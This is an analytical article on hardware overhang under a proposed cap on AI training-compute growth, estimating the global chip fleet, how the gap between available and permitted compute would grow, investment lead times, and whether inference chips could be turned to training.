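# Hardware overhang under a cap on training-compute growth

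## What a cap on training growth leaves uncapped

In the AI safety debate, hardware overhang is the gap between the largest AI training run that the world's existing chips could support and the largest run that the rules allow or that anyone has attempted. It is often raised as an objection to capping how fast training runs may grow from year to year. Such a cap restricts one use of AI chips but not their supply, so the gap can widen for as long as the cap holds. Critics worry that someone will then close the gap all at once, either by breaking the cap or when it ends.

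Developers make a large AI model in a training run, during which many chips work together to adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts its data well. Running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff, is called inference. The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. People tend to discuss numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. The chip fleet is every AI chip installed and working anywhere, whatever its job. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that the best-funded developers, including Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, together probably have less than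 half of the fleet.

### The 0.2 OOM target

In spring 2023 *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post, proposed that humanity hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOM a year until 2050. That is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months, or a hundredfold per decade. The author took the number from the researcher Jaime Sevilla and the form from climate diplomacy, where the 2°C target gave governments something to converge on while they still disagreed about means. The post accordingly has no enforcement scheme. What it has is a formula. In year Y, the training compute C of every model, in FLOP, must satisfy

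log₁₀ C < 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

The limit is based on 2022, when the largest training runs used about 10^24 FLOP. It rises to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, 10^26 in 2032 and about 4 × 10^29 in 2050.

GPT-4 was already over the limit when the post appeared. It used about 18 times the maximum compute for 2023, an amount the formula would not have allowed until March 2029. The author accepted this, called the target in effect a moratorium on anything beyond GPT-4 until then, and argued that the economy would need five to ten years to adapt to such systems anyway. One commenter thought the idea would fail because everyone without a GPT-4 of their own would have to accept second-class status until 2029.

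The largest training runs have since moved further from the line. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports that training compute for the leading models grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, while the target allows 1.58-fold. A cap written today would have to start from the largest run so far, so the logarithm of that run's compute would replace the 24 in the formula, and the year of the agreement would replace 2022. The 2023 post deliberately avoided such a baseline because it would let anyone who wants a looser cap get one by stalling. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, a delay of a little over three months would raise the baseline by as much as a year of growth under the cap.

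The post also used a stricter measure than a plain count of operations. Its "effective training footprint" included the base model's compute in the total for a fine-tuned model, and added together the footprints of models combined into one system. If a new algorithm cut the FLOP needed for a given test score by some factor, the footprint was multiplied by that factor. This brings algorithmic progress under the cap, but someone has to decide what factor to assign each innovation. One suggestion in the post's comments is to track the gains with a basket of benchmarks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. A cap on raw FLOP is easier to check, but it leaves both algorithms and chips uncapped.

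No government appears to have adopted a growth cap in either form. The closest measure is a California bill, SB 27, which its sponsor announced in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill was introduced on 7 December 2026 and would limit the share of compute that developers put into AI research. He says it might also set outright speed limits, which the state could change over time. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described a draft in Congress that would create permits for work on "advanced" AI. Like SB 27, the draft has no fixed rate of growth.

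Both belong to a wider argument in 2026 over "pacing" AI, which means deliberately slowing its development without necessarily stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejected a pause but asked for legislation that includes speed limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his colleague Jared Kaplan (2026) weighed a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to set limits by pretraining loss (a measure of how well a raw model compresses text) instead of by the size of the run.

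### Two meanings of overhang, and two conditions for a jump

The word "overhang" had a different meaning before these proposals. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the research group AI Impacts, uses it for a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. One powerful system would then become many almost at once. If the software instead arrives while it is still very expensive to run, powerful AI stays rare for a time. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a close variant, in which a new algorithm suddenly gets far more out of existing machines.

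In the older picture of hardware overhang, developers have the chips but lack an idea for using them. Under a growth cap, they may have the chips and know how to make a larger run, but lack permission. The two situations raise different concerns, but people confuse them. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post on the confusion, reports that the author's friends gave different definitions when asked, and recommends either dropping the term or reserving it for how quickly the largest training runs could be scaled up. Orders of magnitude (OOM) are a natural unit for that second option. If the fleet could support a run of 10^28 FLOP and the cap allows 10^26, the overhang is 2 OOM.

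A large overhang does no harm by itself. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. The restriction must end suddenly or somebody must evade it, and progress must then be able to catch up, at least mostly, with where it would have been. If the cap lasts and nobody can evade it, what developers would have done without it makes no difference. If developers have the chips but can't use them to make up for the missing years of experience, lifting the cap only restarts progress at the old rate from a lower level.

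Stein-Perlman contrasted two simple models of catch-up after a pause. In one, a developer returns to an underlying curve of progress when the pause ends. In the other, a pause of length t sets capabilities back by t. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where. One way to approach the question is to imagine a GPT-4-sized training run in 2018. The weaker the resulting model would have been than GPT-4, the less can be achieved with chips alone.

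Stein-Perlman did give reasons to expect catch-up to fall short. A run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the developer made one of 10^27 the year before, and an industry that has stopped scaling misses out on the revenue, investment, talent and user data that better models bring in. These judgements aren't backed by measurements, and they apply more to a complete pause than to a growth cap. Under a cap of 58% a year, developers still make a somewhat larger run each year, learn from it and sell the result, which should make catching up easier than it would be after a pause. The growth cap does better on the other condition, because he suggested a gradually rising ceiling instead of one that simply expires.

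### Where the freed chips could go

Once a cap is gone, the obvious use of spare chips is one much larger training run, and an overhang counted in orders of magnitude of training compute measures only that use. Chips can also go to experiments, the many smaller runs in which researchers try out new methods, or to running more copies of an existing model. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose AI 2040 plan calls for an international slowdown. Its *How to pace the US frontier* counts training, experiments and running AIs together as research and development. A cap on the size of the largest run restricts training but not experiments or running AIs.

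Experiments may matter more to AI progress than large training runs. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes most of that progress, perhaps 60% to 80%, to better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more data. It lists compute for experiments as one of the inputs to better algorithms. If this one author's estimate is roughly right, a cap on training growth acts on the smaller source of progress.

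Stein-Perlman doubted that capped developers would make up the loss by finding algorithms faster. He thought that staff who scale up training runs don't switch easily to inventing methods, and that labs already had enough money for algorithmic work. Some improvements also appear, or help, only at larger scale, which is a reason to expect less from experiments under a cap. But the first two reasons concern staff and money, and a growth cap would mostly free chips, which experiments and large runs compete for directly.

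Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 GPUs (the standard type of AI chip) to train and about 8 to run, and added that the gap grows with scale. A model three times the size takes about nine times as much compute to train, because it also needs about three times the data, but only three times as much to run. On these figures, the training cluster could run 1,250 installations of the finished model, each handling many conversations at once. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, estimated that the hardware used to train a human-level model could run a million or more copies simultaneously. Both are rough guesses, but the hardware used to train a model can clearly run many copies of it.

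If a model good enough to do AI research appears while the fleet is large, its developer can run a very large number of copies without breaking a cap on training runs. This is overhang in the older sense of the term. The big training run therefore has to wait for one of Stein-Perlman's two conditions, that the cap ends or somebody cheats, but extra experiments and extra copies do not.

### From a case for speed to a case against caps

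In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument as a reason to build AGI sooner. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI uses to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans.) *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum thread on his essay, quotes the passage, which says that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human experts. The reasoning is that chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year, so a later AGI would have more of them available. If AGI arrives while chips are still scarce relative to its needs, the supply limits how fast it can improve.

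One participant in the thread was puzzled by the idea that the overhang would be small if AGI came very soon, since companies would still have plenty of room to scale up. After an exchange with another reader, the same participant proposed distinguishing ten years of continuous work that end in AGI from ten years without research followed almost immediately by AGI. A growth cap falls between the two, because scaling slows while work on algorithms and chip manufacturing continue.

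Altman's essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute behind their new models grows, which is very like a growth cap. Such a limit could add to an overhang. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz list regulation among the possible sources of a future overhang and say that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge it.

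Readers of the 0.2 OOM proposal raised the same objection. One wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This reader feared that a standing overhang would otherwise make it fairly easy for someone to rush ahead of everyone else. Another replied that the proposed limit, which doubles every 18 months, already rises faster than Moore's law. That reply works only if the number of chips stays constant, but companies are also buying more chips, and Epoch AI describes capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion. A third reader was willing to accept the overhang, arguing that keeping defectors from exploiting it might be easier than solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) on a very short timescale.

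The article *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls the case for speed a pretty bad argument because intelligence probably has thresholds. The step from chimpanzee to human was gradual from one generation to the next but very quick by the standards of evolution. Keeping every chip busy at the frontier would therefore not guarantee gradual change. This is a good argument against racing, but it is no reason to worry less about a stored reserve, because a sudden tenfold increase in training compute could also cross a threshold.

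In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that this would increase the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about, and that even one percent of the sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Altman retorted that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why the effort would fail, as quoted in Daniel (2024), *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, but this does not answer Lovely's objection.

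Lovely's charge is more about whether OpenAI believed its argument than whether the argument is right. OpenAI could also respond that chips put straight into frontier training never pile up as a reserve. But a growth cap would remove that defence, because most new chips would have to go elsewhere. OpenAI has kept building hardware. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, its own inference chip, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026).

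## How large the unused reserve would grow

### Counting the chips

No company or government publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so the total has to be estimated. Nearly every usable figure comes from Epoch AI, which works from chipmakers' revenue, prices and occasional disclosures. Because chips differ greatly in speed, Epoch AI converts its counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

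Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working fleet at about 16 million if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The sales figures are also uncertain, with most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals spanning a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its numbers for Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its recent chips, and least confident in those for Amazon. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while the fleet is growing so fast that most of it shipped in the last two years.

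The fleet tripled in 2025, but newer estimates of growth are a little lower. Epoch AI reports that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *Data Insights* puts growth in total capacity over the latest year at 2.6-fold. The 2.5-fold figure covers only new chips, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the whole fleet will eventually grow at that rate too. An older Epoch AI series shows total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT. There is some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. At 2.5-fold a year, the working fleet would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

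Epoch AI made all these estimates, so a flaw in its method would affect every number that follows. Its separate catalogue, *AI data centers*, so far covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

### What the chips are doing

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) together had about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is a little under 40% of the working fleet. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, openly available models and AI for images, video or biology.

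The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides the power added each year among the Nvidia chips on sale at the time, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second method, which uses the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and gives 1.64 million.

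Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them. Google's and Meta's frontier AI capacity is hard to estimate because both companies also use their chips for other work.

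In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes experiments and training. R&D had a larger share in 2024, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic leaned somewhat more towards R&D. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending to R&D and $2.7 billion to inference, although it estimated the inference figure from a reported profit margin.

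A growth cap restricts only final training runs. If the other leading labs divide their chips roughly as OpenAI does, their final runs occupy less than half of half of 40% of the fleet, or about a tenth at most.

### The gap today

The largest publicly known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Larger runs may exist, since developers have released little data on their closed models since early 2025.

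An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. The 2025 forum post *Slowdown After 2028* assumes that a frontier run lasts three and a half months and achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed. Each H100-equivalent would then contribute about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 70,000 of them, or 0.4% of the fleet at the end of 2025. If every working chip could join a single run, the run would reach about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 230 times Grok 4, a gap of 2.4 OOM. With 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the speed, the gap is 2.1 OOM.

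No one could use all of it. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies compete with one another and have customers to serve. A more realistic measure is the largest training run each developer could do with all the chips it uses.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in December 2025, in millions (90% interval) | Largest possible run, relative to Grok 4 |
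|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 25× |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 23× |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 17× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 15× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 9× |

So each of the five already had a private gap of about 1 to 1.4 OOM, provided that it stopped its experiments and products for a few months and that all its chips could train together. A run at a single site avoids much of the difficulty of getting the chips to train together. By Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates, the largest data centre in May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run 11 times the size of Grok 4's.

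### How the gap grows under a cap

Let h be the yearly growth of the fleet and c the yearly growth that the cap allows, both in OOM. After t years the fleet could support a run 10^(ht) times as large as it can today, while the largest permitted run has grown by a factor of 10^(ct). The gap G, also in OOM, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, so

G(t) = G₀ + (h − c)t

where G₀ is the gap on the day the cap begins. The formula holds as long as the length and efficiency of training runs stay the same and somebody always trains at the limit. With c = 0.2, as in the proposal of 2023, the result depends entirely on h.

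In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, or h = 0.34. At that rate, the gap grows by 0.7 OOM, or fivefold, over five years. With h = 0.5, which is close to the tripling of the world's fleet in 2025, it grows by 1.5 OOM, or 32-fold, over the same period.

The lower of these inputs is out of date. It compared OpenAI's spending in mid-2024 and mid-2025, which ignored gains in compute per dollar. OpenAI's power figures imply that its compute quadrupled in 2025. For the fleet as a whole, the best current figure is growth of 2.5-fold a year, which makes h equal to 0.4 and widens the gap by 1 OOM, or tenfold, in five years. Tenfold is therefore a better central figure than fivefold or 32-fold.

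All of these calculations assume that a growth rate continues for five years, and sustaining that growth takes money. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year. Faster growth requires higher spending, and spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

| Fleet growth per year | h | Gap after five years, relative to today | Yearly spending needed by then |
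|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.15 | about half | $1 trillion |
| 2.2× | 0.34 | 5× | $10 trillion |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 10× | $18 trillion |
| 3.2× | 0.50 | 32× | $59 trillion |

Reaching the 32-fold gap would cost about half of what the world now produces in a year, and even the tenfold gap would cost about a sixth. Epoch AI similarly argues that compute at the leading labs can keep growing at its recent rate only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

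*Slowdown After 2028* projects that funding will run short around 2029. At recent growth rates, one leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which it calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has crossed major capability thresholds by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only because hardware gets cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050. One commenter thought 1.56-fold a year more likely, because chip production would keep expanding and chipmakers' large profit margins would shrink. A cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year allows 1.58-fold growth, which is faster than either estimate, so the gap between available and permitted compute would eventually stop growing.

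A path between these extremes seems more realistic than any row of the table. Suppose the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year for two more years and spending then stays flat. Growth slows gradually toward 1.4-fold a year, because each year's purchases are still large compared with the stock from earlier years. The fleet grows about 1.8-fold in the third year, 1.6-fold in the fourth and 1.5-fold in the fifth. Under the cap, the gap is 2.5 times its present size after two years and about three times after five.

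### How much of the gap comes from the cap

These multiples measure the future gap relative to today's. A cap should be judged by comparing the gap under the cap with the gap that would exist at the same date without it.

The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM). The fleet has grown more slowly, so without a cap the gap between them has been closing. If runs would otherwise grow by r OOM a year, a cap of c OOM a year makes the gap (r − c)t OOM larger after t years than it would be without one. With r at 0.7 and c at 0.2, the cap adds 0.5 OOM a year, however fast the fleet grows.

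Training runs can't outgrow the chip fleet for long. In 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for perhaps another year or two, as labs gave training a larger share of their chips. Suppose that pace lasts two more years and runs then grow in step with a fleet that still expands 2.5-fold a year. Five years from now, the whole fleet's capacity would exceed the largest run by about 1.8 orders of magnitude without a cap and 3.4 with one. The largest capped run would therefore have to grow by 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about 40-fold, to reach its uncapped size. If spending on chips levels off after two years, that jump would be about twelvefold.

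The leading developers' unused reserves could grow faster than the world's. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling each year. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and expand a third faster than the world does. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Under a cap, these two companies would then hold most of the unused training capacity, and they would know how to use it.

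### Closing the gap slowly

The reader of the 2023 proposal who feared a standing overhang argued that AI was moving from a small, constant share of all computing to a much larger one. AI compute could grow only as fast as computing in general before and after this transition, but faster during it. A cap that rose no faster than hardware would stop the transition partway and leave a lasting overhang. Without a cap, the overhang would disappear, but dangerous capabilities might come too quickly. The reader proposed slowing the growth of training compute but keeping it a little faster than that of hardware, so that the gap would close over many years.

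On current numbers, a cap that narrowed the gap between the hardware fleet and the training-compute limit would be a mild restriction. The fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, so the cap would have to allow growth of more than 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A cap of 0.5 OOM a year would slow developers only from fivefold to 3.2-fold annual growth, and it would take a decade to narrow the gap by 1 OOM. If the fleet's growth fell to between 1.4- and 1.6-fold a year, a cap of 0.3 OOM, which doubles the limit every year, would narrow the gap at least as fast.

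This is a reason to tie the cap to the measured growth of the chip fleet plus a small margin, instead of fixing it until 2050. But a surge in chip buying would then loosen the limit on training just when the potential for a large run was growing fastest. Regulators would also need better data than they have now, because estimates of chip sales are uncertain by a factor of two. Another weakness in the argument is that Moore's law may no longer limit the growth of compute once AI systems help to design and make chips.

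### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The formula treats h as independent of the cap. People who argue online about pausing AI have long disagreed about whether this is right. Some say that chipmakers plan around the demand they expect from AI labs, so a long pause in training would lead them to invest less in factories and new designs. Others reply that a handful of labs training new models never accounted for all the demand, and that people would keep using existing models.

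A cap should have only a small direct effect. If final training runs take up about a tenth of the fleet, removing all of them would lower the gap by about 0.05 OOM, and a growth cap doesn't remove them. Developers short of chips for experiments and customers would quickly use any that training freed up.

Chips were certainly in short supply in 2026. Jaime Sevilla, who had suggested the 0.2 OOM figure three years earlier, estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. Google's AI products alone processed 9.7 trillion of them in May 2024 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase that Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, use as a benchmark for growth in AI video. Tokens vary a good deal in how much compute they need, so the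 compute used rose by less. But prices also suggest a shortage, since hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year by May. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still describes demand as exceeding supply in November.

Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025.

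Revenue has grown along with use. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the twelve months to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so a good part of the revenue goes back into chips.

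A cap could still slow chip purchases. Customers pay for models that keep getting better, and Epoch AI connects the explosive demand of 2026 with coding and with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If a cap made each new model a smaller improvement, revenue might grow more slowly, and investors might pay for fewer chips. The size of this effect is a matter of judgement, because no measurement separates demand for existing models from demand that depends on the next one. Efficiency also affects how many chips companies need. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw computing power. This eases the shortage but doesn't end it as long as demand grows even faster. If demand slowed, companies could serve their customers with fewer new chips.

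Financing is the other weak point. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 and now consumes most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded, after a case study of Anthropic, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. AI shares fell sharply that autumn, which Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed partly to investors' worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices don't cancel orders, but they make it more expensive to raise new money, and a cap could deepen doubts about returns.

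A fall in purchases would reduce the reserve only gradually, because AI chips last for several years. Their exact lifespan is disputed, and it matters more when the fleet grows slowly. In a fleet that grows 2.5-fold a year, only about 3% of the computing power is more than four years old. At 1.4-fold growth, the share is about a quarter, and retirements would begin to offset a good part of each year's purchases. A long cap in a weak chip market could therefore leave a smaller reserve than the formula gives.

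### How quickly the fleet can change

Even if investors wanted many more chips, or far fewer, the fleet would take time to adjust. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long each way of expanding takes, from the start of a project until it yields results.

| Way of expanding | Investment by one lab | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
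| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI argued that this slows growth because investors won't risk a thousandfold expansion at once, and instead fund one step, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. On the trend of the time, it would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times push this back to about 2035. Spending on that slower path grows 1.5-fold a year. With improvements in hardware, computing power grows about 2.1-fold a year, close to the rate that produced the fivefold gap.

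The analysis is a forecast, and Epoch AI said the effect might be only half as large. So far, builders have moved faster than forecast. xAI had already built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI originally expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but now estimates it will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

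Lead times matter most at the beginning and end of a growth cap. Companies would have ordered chips and started building data centres before the rule took effect, and many of these would still be coming online two or three years later. OpenAI, for example, expects its data centres to draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. In those first years the gap would probably widen at close to the current rate, even if the cap discouraged new orders. When the cap ended, a developer in a hurry would have to use the chips already installed, because a new data centre large enough to matter would take one to three years to build.

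## Whether inference chips can be turned to training

Companies bought many of the installed chips to run models for customers, which makes different demands on hardware than training does. If a developer wanted to use those chips for a much larger training run, some would be unsuitable, some would be in use for other work, and some would be in the wrong place.

### What a training run needs

Each step of training starts like inference, with the model processing some data and making predictions. The chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter (adjustable number) should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the predictions. In a large run, thousands of chips share every step and have to combine their results before the next one, so a single slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Inference needs far less coordination, because each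 small group of chips holds its own copy of the model and answers its share of requests independently.

The link speed needed for training depends on how developers divide the work among chips. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta does this. Some methods split individual calculations among chips, which then exchange data constantly, and Meta keeps that traffic within one zone of a building. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers and tolerates somewhat slower links. Data parallelism gives each group its own share of the data and combines the resulting updates once per step, so Meta uses it between buildings.

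Training and inference use memory differently. A training cluster stores the parameters, their pending updates and a running history of past updates. An inference chip stores the parameters and a processed form of the text of ongoing conversations. It has to read the parameters from memory again for each new token, so inference benefits more from fast memory than from fast arithmetic. Inference also works well with coarse 4-bit numbers, while frontier training has mostly used 8 or 16 bits.

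Google's newest chips, one for each job, show how far the designs have diverged. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give these specifications:

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 × 10^15 | 10.1 × 10^15 |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Chips in one tightly linked pod | 9,600 | 1,024 |

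The inference chip has 80% of the training chip's peak speed and a third more memory. Its networking is weaker, since its pod is about a ninth of the size. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips "can run various workloads", and the same software runs on both. Google has since further blurred the division between training and inference chips with a third chip, the 8tx, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists for confidential inference.

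### Chips that can't train

At the end of 2025, almost all AI chips could do both training and inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts Nvidia chips, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Specialised inference chips only began to arrive in quantity in 2026.

One type of inference chip replaces the usual separate memory with a small amount of very fast memory on the chip. Nvidia's Groq 3 is an example, and Nvidia (2026) announced in August that racks of it were in full production. According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip holds 500 megabytes and a rack contains 256 chips, so a rack holds 128 gigabytes, less than a single TPU 8t. Training a model with a trillion parameters commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes before counting any data. That would fill the memory of 125 racks or about 75 TPU 8ts.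 Nvidia sells the racks as an addition to its Vera Rubin GPUs, which it still describes as general-purpose, so a data centre that buys the racks probably also has chips that can train models.

The Canadian company Taalas goes further and builds the parameters of a single model into the transistors of its HC1 chip, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains. The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, although customers can make light adjustments through small add-on sets of parameters, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The chip could not be rewired to train a new frontier model. AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs.

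OpenAI's Jalapeño is harder to classify. OpenAI planned to start using it for customer queries later in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI built the chip around the memory movement and networking that serving requires. But OpenAI says it will work with all large language models, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Broadcom unveil first AI inference chip*. That flexibility is enough to make it useful for one kind of training.

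### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Developers use it heavily to teach models to reason. Making the attempts is inference, so any chip that can run the latest version of the model can do it.

Generating attempts also takes up much of the hardware. Epoch AI's example is INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by Prime Intellect that trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of many separate computers. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. The attempts could come from a version of the model a few steps out of date, so the two groups didn't have to wait for each other. Google describes the TPU 8i as optimised for generating attempts during training as well as for serving.

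This changes which chips are suitable. Let s be the share of available computing power on chips that can do the full training calculation, and g the share of a run's work spent generating attempts. If all the other chips can generate attempts, the usable share of the computing power is the smaller of 1 and s/(1 − g). When g is zero, as in ordinary pretraining on text, the usable share is s. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, g is 0.8, so the developer could use every chip if at least a fifth of the computing power were on chips that can train. HC1-type chips can't generate attempts for such a run, because each update changes the model and the model on these chips is fixed.

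INTELLECT-2 was small by frontier standards, and it discarded attempts that gave no useful training signal, which raised the share of compute spent on inference. The leading developers don't publish this share for their own runs. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for memory during generation, so adding more of them raises a run's FLOP count by less than their peak speeds suggest. Still, an inference fleet is much more useful as a reserve for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

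### Training across several sites

No single site holds much of the fleet, so even a run using only one company's chips would probably have to span several data centres. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the penalty for this is smaller than many people had assumed.

Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in Chicago and then split between Chicago and Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. The split run was over 96% as fast as the Chicago run. Since it began pretraining Llama 4, Meta has run jobs over shorter distances on 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, with 11% of the traffic passing between buildings. Li and colleagues report high utilisation but give no single-building run for comparison.

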